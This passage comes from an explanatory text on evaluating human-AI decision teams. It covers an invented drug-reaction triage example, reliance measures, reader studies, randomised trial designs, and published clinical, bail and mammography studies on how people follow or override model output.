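| Team | 43 | 790 | 86% | 83.2% | 83.3% |

The team has the highest accuracy, but its sensitivity is four percentage points below the model's. Compared with the model alone, the team spares 30 participants an unnecessary night in hospital but sends home 2 more who will have a life-threatening reaction. Accuracy weights these two errors equally, so it rises when the team avoids 15 unnecessary nights for each extra reaction it misses. Net benefit at the 5% threshold used earlier weights one missed reaction the same as 19 unnecessary nights, so the team scores slightly lower than the model (0.0346 against 0.0350). If a missed reaction is worse than 19 unnecessary nights,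 the team falls further behind.

### What the team has to beat

Comparing the team with the unaided physician tests whether the model helps. Researchers call an improvement over the unaided person *augmentation*. The Drug A team achieves it, catching 3 more reactions and raising 30 fewer false alarms. Comparing the team with the model alone tests whether the physician helps. A company needs this comparison if it describes the physician's review as a safeguard. In this example, the physician's review reduces false alarms but causes the team to miss more reactions. A team that performs better than both the person and the model has *synergy*. The Drug A team has synergy in accuracy but not in sensitivity.

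To show that a system is better than current practice, an evaluation has to compare it with what people do now, which may not be the unaided human. In the earlier Drug A trials, current practice was to keep everyone in hospital. Compared with that, the team saves 790 nights and misses 7 reactions. In cardiology, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, ran a randomised trial of care assisted by a language model against usual care. That comparison can show whether the assistance improves on usual care, but finding out whether cardiologists improve on the model would require a comparison with the model alone.

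Testing for synergy by comparing a team with whichever scored higher alone, the person or the model, is biased against the team, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be an overestimate. If the person and the model are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 4 points, the higher score will exceed the true value by about 2.3 points on average. A team that is just as good would then seem worse on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the comparator before they see the results.

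### What 50 reactions can show

Because the model and the team judged the same participants, only the reactions that one caught and the other missed show which is more sensitive. The team caught 3 reactions that the model had missed and missed 5 that the model had caught. *McNemar's test* gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two kinds of disagreement were equally likely. The chance that the team would catch 3 or fewer of these 8 reactions is then 93/256, and doubling it to allow for either direction gives p = 0.73. The test provides no real evidence that the team is less sensitive than the model.

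It provides no evidence that they are equally sensitive either. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 points worse to 7 points better. If *d* is the share of reactions on which the model and team differ and δ is the true difference in sensitivity, the number of reactions needed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference is roughly

*n* = [1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − δ²)]² / δ²

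With *d* = 0.16 and δ = 0.04, as in the example, the company needs about 780 reactions. At 50 reactions per 1,000 participants, that means more than 15,000 participants.

The improvement in specificity is measured on far more people. If the model and the team differed on fewer than about 200 of the 950 participants without a reaction, a net gain of 30 would be statistically significant. So the company can probably confirm this benefit, which it cares less about, but the possible harm remains uncertain.

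The company could make the test smaller by collecting extra reactions from other trials. But physicians may behave differently when reactions are common, as the galaxy experiment described earlier suggests, so the company would still need some testing with reactions at their natural rate.

### Superiority and non-inferiority

A *superiority* test succeeds if the whole confidence interval lies on the better side of zero. A *non-inferiority* test succeeds if the worst end of the interval stays within the non-inferiority margin. If the company sets that margin at 5 points below the model's sensitivity, the team fails this test, because the interval reaches 15 points below. The team's sensitivity is not significantly lower than the model's (p = 0.73), but that doesn't prove that the physician does no harm.

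The right test depends on the claim. If a model is meant to save work, it may be enough that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one. If the physician is meant to make the model safer, the team should be superior to the model alone on missed reactions. Showing non-inferiority can also take many cases. The company would need about 500 reactions with the same amount of disagreement, a 5-point margin and no true difference. A wider margin reduces that number, so the margin needs a clinical justification, as the one used for AIM-NASH will illustrate.

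### Reader studies

In a *reader study*, people judge stored cases whose outcomes the researchers already know. In the usual version, with many readers and many cases:

1. Researchers collect cases that the developers never used, and recruit readers who resemble the intended users.
2. Every reader judges every case, once with the model's output and once without it.
3. Researchers subtract each reader's unaided performance from the same reader's performance with the model.
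4. They average these differences over the readers, and calculate how much the average might change with other readers and other cases.

Having each reader judge every case both with and without the model's output is efficient, because easy cases and skilled readers affect both conditions equally. But readers may remember cases they have already judged. In a *crossover* study, each reader judges half of the cases with the output and half without, waits through a *washout* period of several weeks, and then judges them all again with the conditions swapped. Different readers start with different halves, so practice and fatigue don't favour one condition. A washout can't make readers forget a very memorable case or unlearn a general lesson from the model.

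In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, which had no washout period, 42 physicians diagnosed 40 cases and then reconsidered all of them with a model's suggestions on the same day. Some of any improvement in such a study could come from thinking about each case twice. The Drug A test has the same weakness, although it does measure the planned arrangement, because physicians will also look twice in actual use. The company could measure the effect of the second look by asking some physicians to reconsider their decisions without a rating.

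Both readers and cases are samples, and adding more of one can't make up for having too few of the other. For the average difference made by the output, a simple formula is

variance = V_reader/*R* + V_case/*C* + V_rest/(*R* × *C*)

where *R* is the number of readers, *C* is the number of cases, and the first two V terms describe how much the model's effect varies between readers and between cases. Suppose these variances are 16, 900 and 1,600 in squared percentage points. (These figures are invented.) Ten readers and 200 cases then give a standard error of 2.6 points. Doubling the readers reduces it to 2.4 points, and doubling the cases reduces it to 2.1. An analyst who treated the 2,000 readings as unrelated would report 1.1 points and might announce an effect that isn't there.

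In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians scored significantly better after seeing a model's output (p = 0.006), but they judged only five cases, and the model may just have been good at those five diseases. With the variances above, such a study would have a standard error of about 14 points, and adding a thousand physicians would hardly lower it. Drug A has the opposite problem because one physician judged all 1,000 participants, so the company cannot calculate from these data how a second physician would do.

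### Randomised trials and before-and-after studies

A reader study can't show whether people use the model the same way at work, or whether patients fare better. Researchers can test both with a randomised trial in clinical practice, for which they have to decide what to randomise.

Randomising by case means showing the model's output for some cases and hiding it for others. The same clinicians work in both conditions, so differences in skill cancel out. But a clinician who learns from the model will also do better on the cases without it, so the trial will underestimate the model's benefit.

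Randomising by clinician mostly avoids this problem at the cost of a larger trial, because cases handled by one person tend to have similar results. If each clinician handles *m* cases and the correlation between their results is ρ, the trial's *n* cases are worth only

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 clinicians, 50 cases each and a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 cases are worth about 290.

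Researchers need to randomise by site when a tool changes how a whole department works, for example by reordering its queue. Ten hospitals with 100 cases each and the same correlation would be equivalent to only 168 independent cases. With so few sites, one unusual hospital can also distort the result.

A before-and-after study compares results before and after a tool is introduced. It is cheap and includes everybody, but it can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. If a hospital adopts a model and a better blood test in the same month, it can't tell from its records which one helped. Introducing the tool at several hospitals in random order makes such coincidences less likely to mislead.

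### Comparing decisions when some outcomes are hidden

A randomised trial in court still faces the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael, Imai and their colleagues solve part of it in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* They count two errors: releasing someone who is then rearrested, and demanding cash bail from someone who would not have been rearrested. Nobody can observe the second error directly. But if a court shows judges a risk score in a random half of cases, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would not be rearrested if released. If judges release more of these people in one half, they therefore make about that many fewer unnecessary demands for bail in that half.

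For example, suppose that without the score, judges release 750 of 1,000 people, and 180 of them are rearrested. With the score, judges release 770 of another 1,000, and 176 are rearrested. (These figures are invented.) Harmful releases fall by 4. Correct releases rise from 570 to 594, so unnecessary bail demands fall by 24. The score has prevented 28 errors per 1,000 cases, although we don't know the total number of errors in either group. In general, if an unnecessary bail demand is ℓ times as bad as a harmful release,

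change in weighted errors = change in harmful releases − ℓ × change in correct releases

The method depends on several assumptions. The cases that come with a score must be chosen at random, or the researchers must have recorded everything that influenced the choice. Either way, every case must have had some chance of coming with a score and some chance of coming without one. The score can affect the outcome only through the judge's decision. A judge who told defendants their scores could violate this assumption, and so could a Drug A physician who told participants theirs, since a participant who hears "low risk" may ignore early symptoms at home. Seeing a score in one case also mustn't change the judge's decision in another. The method considers only what a person would do if released without cash bail, so demanding bail from someone who would be rearrested even after paying it still counts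 as a correct decision.

The experiment has no group in which the score alone determines the decision. When the score recommends release and the judge demands bail, nobody knows what would have happened if the recommendation had been followed, so the researchers calculate the best and worst possible results. The range between them is narrow when such cases are rare, and they made up 7.4% of the cases in which judges saw the score.

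The researchers applied the method to 1,891 first-arrest cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, about 40% of the cases in their trial. The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on criminal history and age. Judges agreed with its recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75% when they saw it, but seeing it did not significantly reduce their error rate. The formula alone would have demanded bail unnecessarily more often than the judges did. For new crimes, the judges alone were preferable to the formula if an unnecessary bail demand counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a harmful release. The results were inconclusive at lower ratios, and they did not favour the formula at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

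In an earlier version of the paper, the judges were preferable for new violent crimes once the ratio reached only 0.35. The language model Llama 3, given the same information as the formula, was also harsher than the judges. Little can be inferred from this about today's models, which are far stronger, though any model would lack what judges learn at the hearing.

### What pooled experiments have found

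*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known synthesis of team experiments, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, mostly with systems that predate generative AI. To combine different measures, it expressed each difference in standard deviations. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than unaided people, but 0.23 worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. By the second comparison, teams did worse on decisions but better on creating content. Teams tended to outperform both people and the model when people were the better of the two, but to do worse than the model when it was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites one task in which people scored 55%, the model 73% and the team 69%.

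*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the synthesis found no overall loss or gain among the newer studies, from 2022 and 2023, which left open the possibility that newer systems would make better partners.

So far, human-AI teams have not, on average, outperformed the better of the two alone. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published an update on generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents find the studies and extract the numbers. The update covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier synthesis. Teams did 0.53 standard deviations better than unaided people, but 0.35 worse than the better of the two alone (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52 worse). The update doesn't prove that the shortfall has grown since 2024, because the tasks and participants also changed.

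The first average draws on 451 experiments, but the second on only 54, because few researchers measured the model alone. So we can't learn from most published experiments whether the person added anything. The results also vary too much for either average to predict how a particular team will do. When the researchers removed eight outlying experiments, the shortfall fell from 0.35 to 0.20 but remained significant. Some of it may reflect the trap described above, since the team is compared with the better of two measured scores.

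Teams did better when the person and the model handled different parts of the task. This fits the fact-checking experiment described earlier, in which dividing the statements worked better than showing people the model's probability for all of them. But studies that divide the work may differ in other ways, and the researchers treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test.

Combining people and models can also improve accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than either kind alone because people and models made different errors, which partly cancelled out. This is a good reason to collect independent answers, but weaker support for having one physician review one model, because a physician who has seen the model's output no longer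 gives an independent answer.

### Clinicians using language models

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Very few of them compared clinicians with and without a model. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria. Two of these reported combined scores for diagnosis and management, with an average improvement of 4.9 points (95% interval 0.7 to 9.1). But the next study's result would be expected to fall anywhere from 32 points worse to 41 points better. Another pair of studies, on diagnostic accuracy, gave an interval wide enough to be compatible with almost any effect.

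In a widely cited 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8). The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The physicians had an hour for up to six cases, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, so they may have had little time to consult the model properly. Another explanation is that they gave the model too little information. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* tested this using chat logs from two randomised trials. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, while others typed short queries or their own summaries, but no approach was associated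 with higher scores. Physicians may also have seen good answers and not acted on them, which is a question about reliance that the next section covers.

Clinicians did benefit in the trial by Everett and colleagues, described earlier, where a version of GPT-4 showed its own analysis alongside theirs. So how a model presents its output may matter a great deal, although the two trials also differed in their cases and scoring. According to *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier account of the trial, the model alone scored 90%, compared with 82% and 85% for the two groups that used it. The difference was not significant, but a trial of 70 clinicians is too small for that to show that the teams matched the model.

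In both trials the model alone received a complete written case. In a clinic, someone first has to question and examine the patient and decide what to write down. The model's scores of 90% and 92% are therefore a fair benchmark for reasoning about a finished case file, but not for how well it would run a clinic without physicians.

A synthesis of 52 clinical studies, summarised in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, also found that AI helps clinicians but that teams rarely achieve full synergy. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first. This suggests that judging first, which gives the Drug A company cleaner data, may also make its human-AI team perform worse.

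### Mammography screening in practice

The largest completed trial in this field, the Swedish MASAI trial, tested a model in ordinary screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, the model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The model also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

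The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The interval's upper limit is just below 1.20, the non-inferiority margin the researchers had set in advance, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was non-inferior. It did not show superiority, because the interval includes 1. Headlines such as AusDoc's therefore go beyond the evidence, as does the statement in ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers, so the comparison depended on fewer than 200 events in a trial of over 100,000 women.

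Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These figures imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without, so most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers and only a little from missing fewer. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones must have been cancers that, without AI, would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial's results so far don't show how many.

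The saving in work is much clearer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screen reading fell by 44%. MASAI is therefore good evidence that one radiologist with this model can usually replace two without it. It can't show whether a radiologist with the model does better than the model alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram.

Recruitment has begun in the United Kingdom for EDITH, a larger trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will run over the next three years.

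### What stronger models change

A better model makes it easier for the team to beat the unaided human but harder for the team to beat the model. In the 2026 synthesis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it was better than they were. Beating the model gets harder because of the arithmetic of rescued and spoiled answers given earlier. Suppose a person wrongly overrules 5% of a model's correct answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, the person has to correct 45% of its errors for the team to match the model. If the model is right 95% of the time, the person has to correct 95% of them. Above about 95.2%, the team can't match the model even if the person corrects every error.

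Published trials can't yet show how far this has gone, because the models they test are out of date long before the results appear. Both clinician trials used GPT-4, which newer models have far surpassed. The simulation with GPT-5.6 Sol described earlier agrees with the arithmetic, since having people make every decision lowered the model's accuracy.

A person can still improve on a very strong model by overruling it rarely and only with good reason, for example after noticing something about the patient that was not in the model's input. To test whether this happens, an evaluator should include cases where the person has information the model lacks. A reader study that gives people and the model exactly the same file leaves out the person's main advantage.

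### Do laboratory readers behave like practitioners?

Many of these results come from people judging stored cases. They know that researchers are watching and that no patient will suffer from a mistake. The Drug A physician knows that every participant in the files was observed in hospital throughout the trial, and so might send people home more readily than in a live trial.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) raises a more specific objection, that teams may do badly in experiments partly because participants don't get the chance to learn. People who are told the correct answer after each case can learn when the model is reliable and when their own judgement is. The 2026 synthesis offers some support for the wider worry, since crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did.

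But real work doesn't always provide better conditions. A radiologist may wait two years to learn about a missed cancer, and a judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done. Practitioners may also be busier than study participants. The Dane County trial took place in a real court, and the score still didn't help, while MASAI also took place in practice and had good results. Laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate how well people and models perform together at work, so the evaluator has to ask how the test differs from the job.

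For Drug A, physicians would get feedback quickly, because a reaction appears within a day. The company could let them practise on some of the earlier cases and tell them each outcome before testing them on the rest. It should do so only if physicians in the new trial will get the same practice and feedback. Once the trial starts, the company can compare how often physicians change their decisions after seeing the rating with how often they did so in the test. If the two rates differ widely, the test results no longer describe how physicians and the model perform together in the trial.

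## Measuring when people follow or override the model

In the Drug A test, the physician decided correctly for 80.0% of participants without the model's rating and 83.3% with it. The rating may have changed a few decisions, nearly all for the better, or it may have changed many, with the improvements only slightly outnumbering the new mistakes. In the second case, a small decline in the model's accuracy could eliminate the gain. To find out which happened, the company has to look at *appropriate reliance*, which is whether the physician followed the model when it was right and departed from it when it was wrong.

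The physician recorded a provisional decision before seeing each rating, so the company can sort the 1,000 invented cases by who was right at that point:

| Before the physician saw the rating | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 680 | 0 |
| Only the model right | 125 | 110 | 15 |
| Only the physician right | 120 | 43 | 77 |
| Both wrong | 75 | 0 | 75 |
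| Total | 1,000 | 833 | 167 |

We assume that the physician never changed a decision that the rating confirmed, so the 75 cases that both got wrong stay wrong. This assumption is plausible when there are only two options, but with more, a wrong suggestion might prompt someone to reconsider and find the right answer.

When only the model was right, the physician switched to its answer in 110 of 125 cases (88%). When only the physician was right, the physician kept that answer in 43 of 120 (36%). Seeing the ratings therefore corrected 110 mistakes and caused 77, raising the number of right decisions from 800 to 833. With perfect reliance, the physician would have ended up with the right answer whenever either of them had it, and accuracy would have reached 92.5%. The model alone scored 80.5% and the team scored 83.3%, so the team achieved less than a quarter of the possible improvement over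 the model.

The physician also followed the model more often when it cleared a participant than when it flagged one. The physician followed it in 107 of the 120 cases (89%) where it cleared someone the physician had wanted to keep in hospital, but in only 80 of the 125 (64%) where it flagged someone the physician had wanted to send home. (These group sizes match those in the table only by coincidence.) Among participants who went on to have the reaction, the model flagged between 8 and 10 whom the physician had provisionally cleared (the totals fit any number in that range), and the physician sent 5 of them home anyway. These were the flags that could have prevented the most harm, and the physician followed at most half of them, not 88%.

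*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a real breakdown of this kind. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer with citations from CORA, a language-model system that looks up medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where only CORA was right, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where only they were right. In the 44 cases where both were wrong, no physician found the right answer, so the assumption made for Drug A seems realistic. The counts also imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the physicians who used it.

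### Agreement after people have seen the output

The final Drug A decisions match the model's rating in 942 cases (94.2%), which are the 755 where the two already agreed and the 187 where the physician switched. Kappa rises from 0.31 to about 0.83, and the 77 switches from a right answer to a wrong one contributed to that rise. The physician had seen the model's ratings before making the final decisions, so the rise measures the model's influence and is not evidence that a physician independently confirmed the ratings.

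An *override* is a final decision that differs from the model's output. The physician made 58 overrides, of which 43 were right. Neither a high override rate nor a high acceptance rate is good in itself. The model was wrong in 195 cases, so an ideal physician would have overridden it far more often. But it was right in the other 805, so a physician who was told to be more sceptical and began overriding at random would mostly turn right decisions into wrong ones.

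Some researchers still measure excessive reliance by agreement. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, whether or not it was correct. Agreement was 58.9% without explanations of the AI's fairness and 56.6% with them, but the difference was not significant. Even a large drop would have been hard to interpret, because participants might have been rejecting correct recommendations.

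The rate at which people agree with wrong output can also overstate the model's influence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 physicians carried out 260 simulated consultations. An AI assistant generated suggestions in all of them, but the physicians could see the suggestions only in a random selection. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of cases with the suggestions visible and 38.8% with them hidden, after statistical adjustment. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, because the physicians and the assistant tended to make the same mistakes. The remaining 17 percentage points could be due to the assistant's influence, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

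### Measures of reliance and the data they need

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues define two ratios, which together describe how well a person uses the model:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one / all cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer against the model's wrong one / all cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong

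For Drug A, these are the 88% and 36% calculated above. Perfect reliance would make both 100%. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the model's output, because nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgement.

An older approach counts every wrong output that a person ends up agreeing with as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this approach in about 10 of the 22 studies it reviewed. By that count, the Drug A physician over-relied on the model in 152 of the 195 cases where it was wrong. But in 75 of those cases, the physician had made the same mistake before seeing the model's rating.

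The two ratios are easiest to interpret together. A physician who followed the model in a random 76% of disagreements would have a relative AI reliance of 76% and a relative self-reliance of 24%, which add up to 100%. The Drug A physician's ratios add up to 124%, so the physician had some ability to tell good ratings from bad ones.

Schemmer and colleagues tested 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews with AI advice. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept their own right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). The researchers took the higher figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, so it seems more likely that they ignored most advice, good or bad.

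When judgements are numbers, such as probabilities, researchers can calculate the *weight of advice*, which measures how far a person moves towards the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A physician who puts a participant's risk at 4%, sees the model's estimate of 12% and settles on 8% has a weight of advice of 0.5, which is about the average for the pathology experts described earlier. The measure is undefined if the first estimate equals the model's, and erratic if the two are close. It also leaves out the outcome, so it can't show whether 0.5 is too high or too low given how good the model is.

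Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging each decision only by whether the model turned out to be right. Someone who follows a model that is right 95% of the time has usually made a sensible choice, even in the cases where it fails. They therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the model each are to be right, and chooses between their answers accordingly. Their method uses four scores:

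- The *baseline* is the better of always using the person's first answer and always using the model's.
- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score when forced to follow the model in as many disagreements as the person did.
- The *actual score* is what the person achieved with the model.

From these, they calculate two losses:

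reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

The reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

For Drug A, the baseline is 80.5% and the actual score is 83.3%. The benchmark is 92.5% if the ideal decision-maker has perfect hindsight. The model was right in only 125 of the 245 disagreements, but the physician followed it in 187. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 187 times would choose those 125 cases and 62 others, and would get 86.3% of all cases right. The reliance loss is therefore 6.2/12.0, or 0.52, and the discrimination loss is 3.0/12.0, or 0.25. By this calculation, the team lost about twice as much accuracy by following the model too often as by following it in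 the wrong cases.

These figures assume perfect hindsight, which nobody has, so they overstate what a real physician could have gained. Guo and colleagues treat such a benchmark as an upper limit. They get a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group.

Accuracy is also a poor score for Drug A, and the method can use others. If every error counts the same, a decision-maker who knew only the two ratings would send home everyone the model and physician disagreed about, because few of those people have the reaction. Accuracy would be about 91%, but at least 13 of the 50 reactions would happen at home. If a missed reaction instead counts as much as 19 unnecessary nights in hospital, admission is justified when the risk of a reaction is above 5%. At least 6.4% of the participants flagged only by the model had the reaction, and at most 4.2% of those flagged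 only by the physician did, so the best rule based on the two ratings alone is to follow the model every time. With this weighting, the physician's review helps only if the physician can tell from the case file which of the people they disagree about are likely to have the reaction.

The distinction between the two losses can change what a company should do. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission test questions with AI advice. They found that most of the loss came from people following the AI on the wrong questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people follow the AI too often. People did follow it too often, but this added very little to the loss, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have done little good. Participants needed help recognising doubtful answers.

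| Measure | Data needed for each case |
|---|---|
| Agreement after exposure | Model's output, final decision |
| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | First answer, model's output, final decision, right answer |
| Weight of advice | First estimate, model's estimate and final estimate, all as numbers |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | The same as for the two ratios, a score for each kind of result, and enough detail to group similar cases |

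In an output-first design, people see the output before giving any answer, so an evaluator can't calculate the two ratios or the weight of advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which had people answer before seeing the output in at least some experiments. An evaluator could try to estimate the losses using answers from a separate unaided group, but would have to assume that both groups would have answered alike without the output.

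Crossover reader studies also record unaided answers, but at a different time from the assisted ones. In a crossover trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), 477 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (9.1%) were right where the same pathologist's unassisted diagnosis was wrong. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, since pathologists don't always give the same answer when they see a slide twice.

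### Testing people with planted errors

Relative self-reliance is hard to measure with precision, because it uses only cases where the model is wrong and the person is right at first. Chanda and colleagues had only 48 such cases, and their 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. A model that is right 98% of the time would make about 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and people would be right at first in only some of those. Researchers therefore often plant errors by replacing some correct outputs with convincing wrong ones, ideally in randomly chosen cases, and measure how often people accept them.

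Measuring the harm done by wrong advice requires a group that works without advice. Suppose people get 60% of a set of cases right alone, 80% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. Right advice raises accuracy by 20 points, and wrong advice lowers it by 10. Without the unaided group, a study would show only the 30-point gap between right and wrong advice, not how much of it is harm.

Researchers choose how many errors to plant, so the overall accuracy in such a test doesn't predict accuracy in real use. The rate at which people follow wrong output is more informative, but it may also depend on how common errors are. People may become wary if every second output is wrong, and may stop checking after seeing 500 correct ones in a row.

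Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones. A model's real errors often occur in cases that are difficult for people too, while a planted error can occur in an easy case. But a researcher who always plants the most tempting wrong diagnosis may make the test harder than real practice. Because planting errors in live care would endanger patients, these tests have to be run in a laboratory and share the limits of other laboratory studies.

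### Trials of automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were also misled, but less often, with 82.3% and 45.5% rated correctly.

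A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20).

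If all of the loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points in each. It may have been larger for those who read the wrong advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But both groups had AI advice, so some of the difference could come from help that the first group didn't get. The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to make wrong advice harmless.

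How often people override a model also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If the Drug A physician could accept a rating with one click but had to write a justification for overriding it, the override rate the company measured would partly reflect that extra work.

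*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that analysed right and wrong advice separately. Wrong advice often reduced performance, but in the studies that measured agreement, participants agreed with it less often than with right advice. Experts and more self-confident participants were less likely than others to follow wrong advice.

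AI advice can make people less willing to say they don't know, and an evaluation that allows only definite answers can miss this effect. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who had access to AI advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", although the advice was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. When paid for accuracy, participants relied on the AI less and overrode it more often. In the Drug A trial, the company could let physicians record that they are unsure, both before and after they see the rating.

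### Explanations, citations and displayed confidence

Developers often add explanations hoping that people will notice when the model is wrong. In the hotel review experiment, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance hardly changed. The benefit was modest and only just significant (p = 0.05).

Other explanations have made people worse at resisting wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based ones. But they also led to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation, by 1.0% to 24.6% (95% interval).

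Citations had a similar effect in the study by Chanda and colleagues. When CORA was right and the physician was initially wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 34% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician was initially right, physicians kept their own answer in 92% of cases if they thought no citation supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 cases (35%) if they thought one did. The researchers didn't assign support at random, so it may not have caused all of this difference. Physicians who already find an answer convincing may judge its citations more generously. Still, a company can't assume that showing sources protects people from wrong answers.

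*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) had 240 participants judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. Seeing the separate conclusions made people follow the combined advice more often when the two agreed, but made no difference when they conflicted. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed, so agreement was no reason for extra trust. When advice is right this often, almost anything that makes people follow it more is likely to raise their accuracy, even if they are no better at noticing the AI's mistakes.

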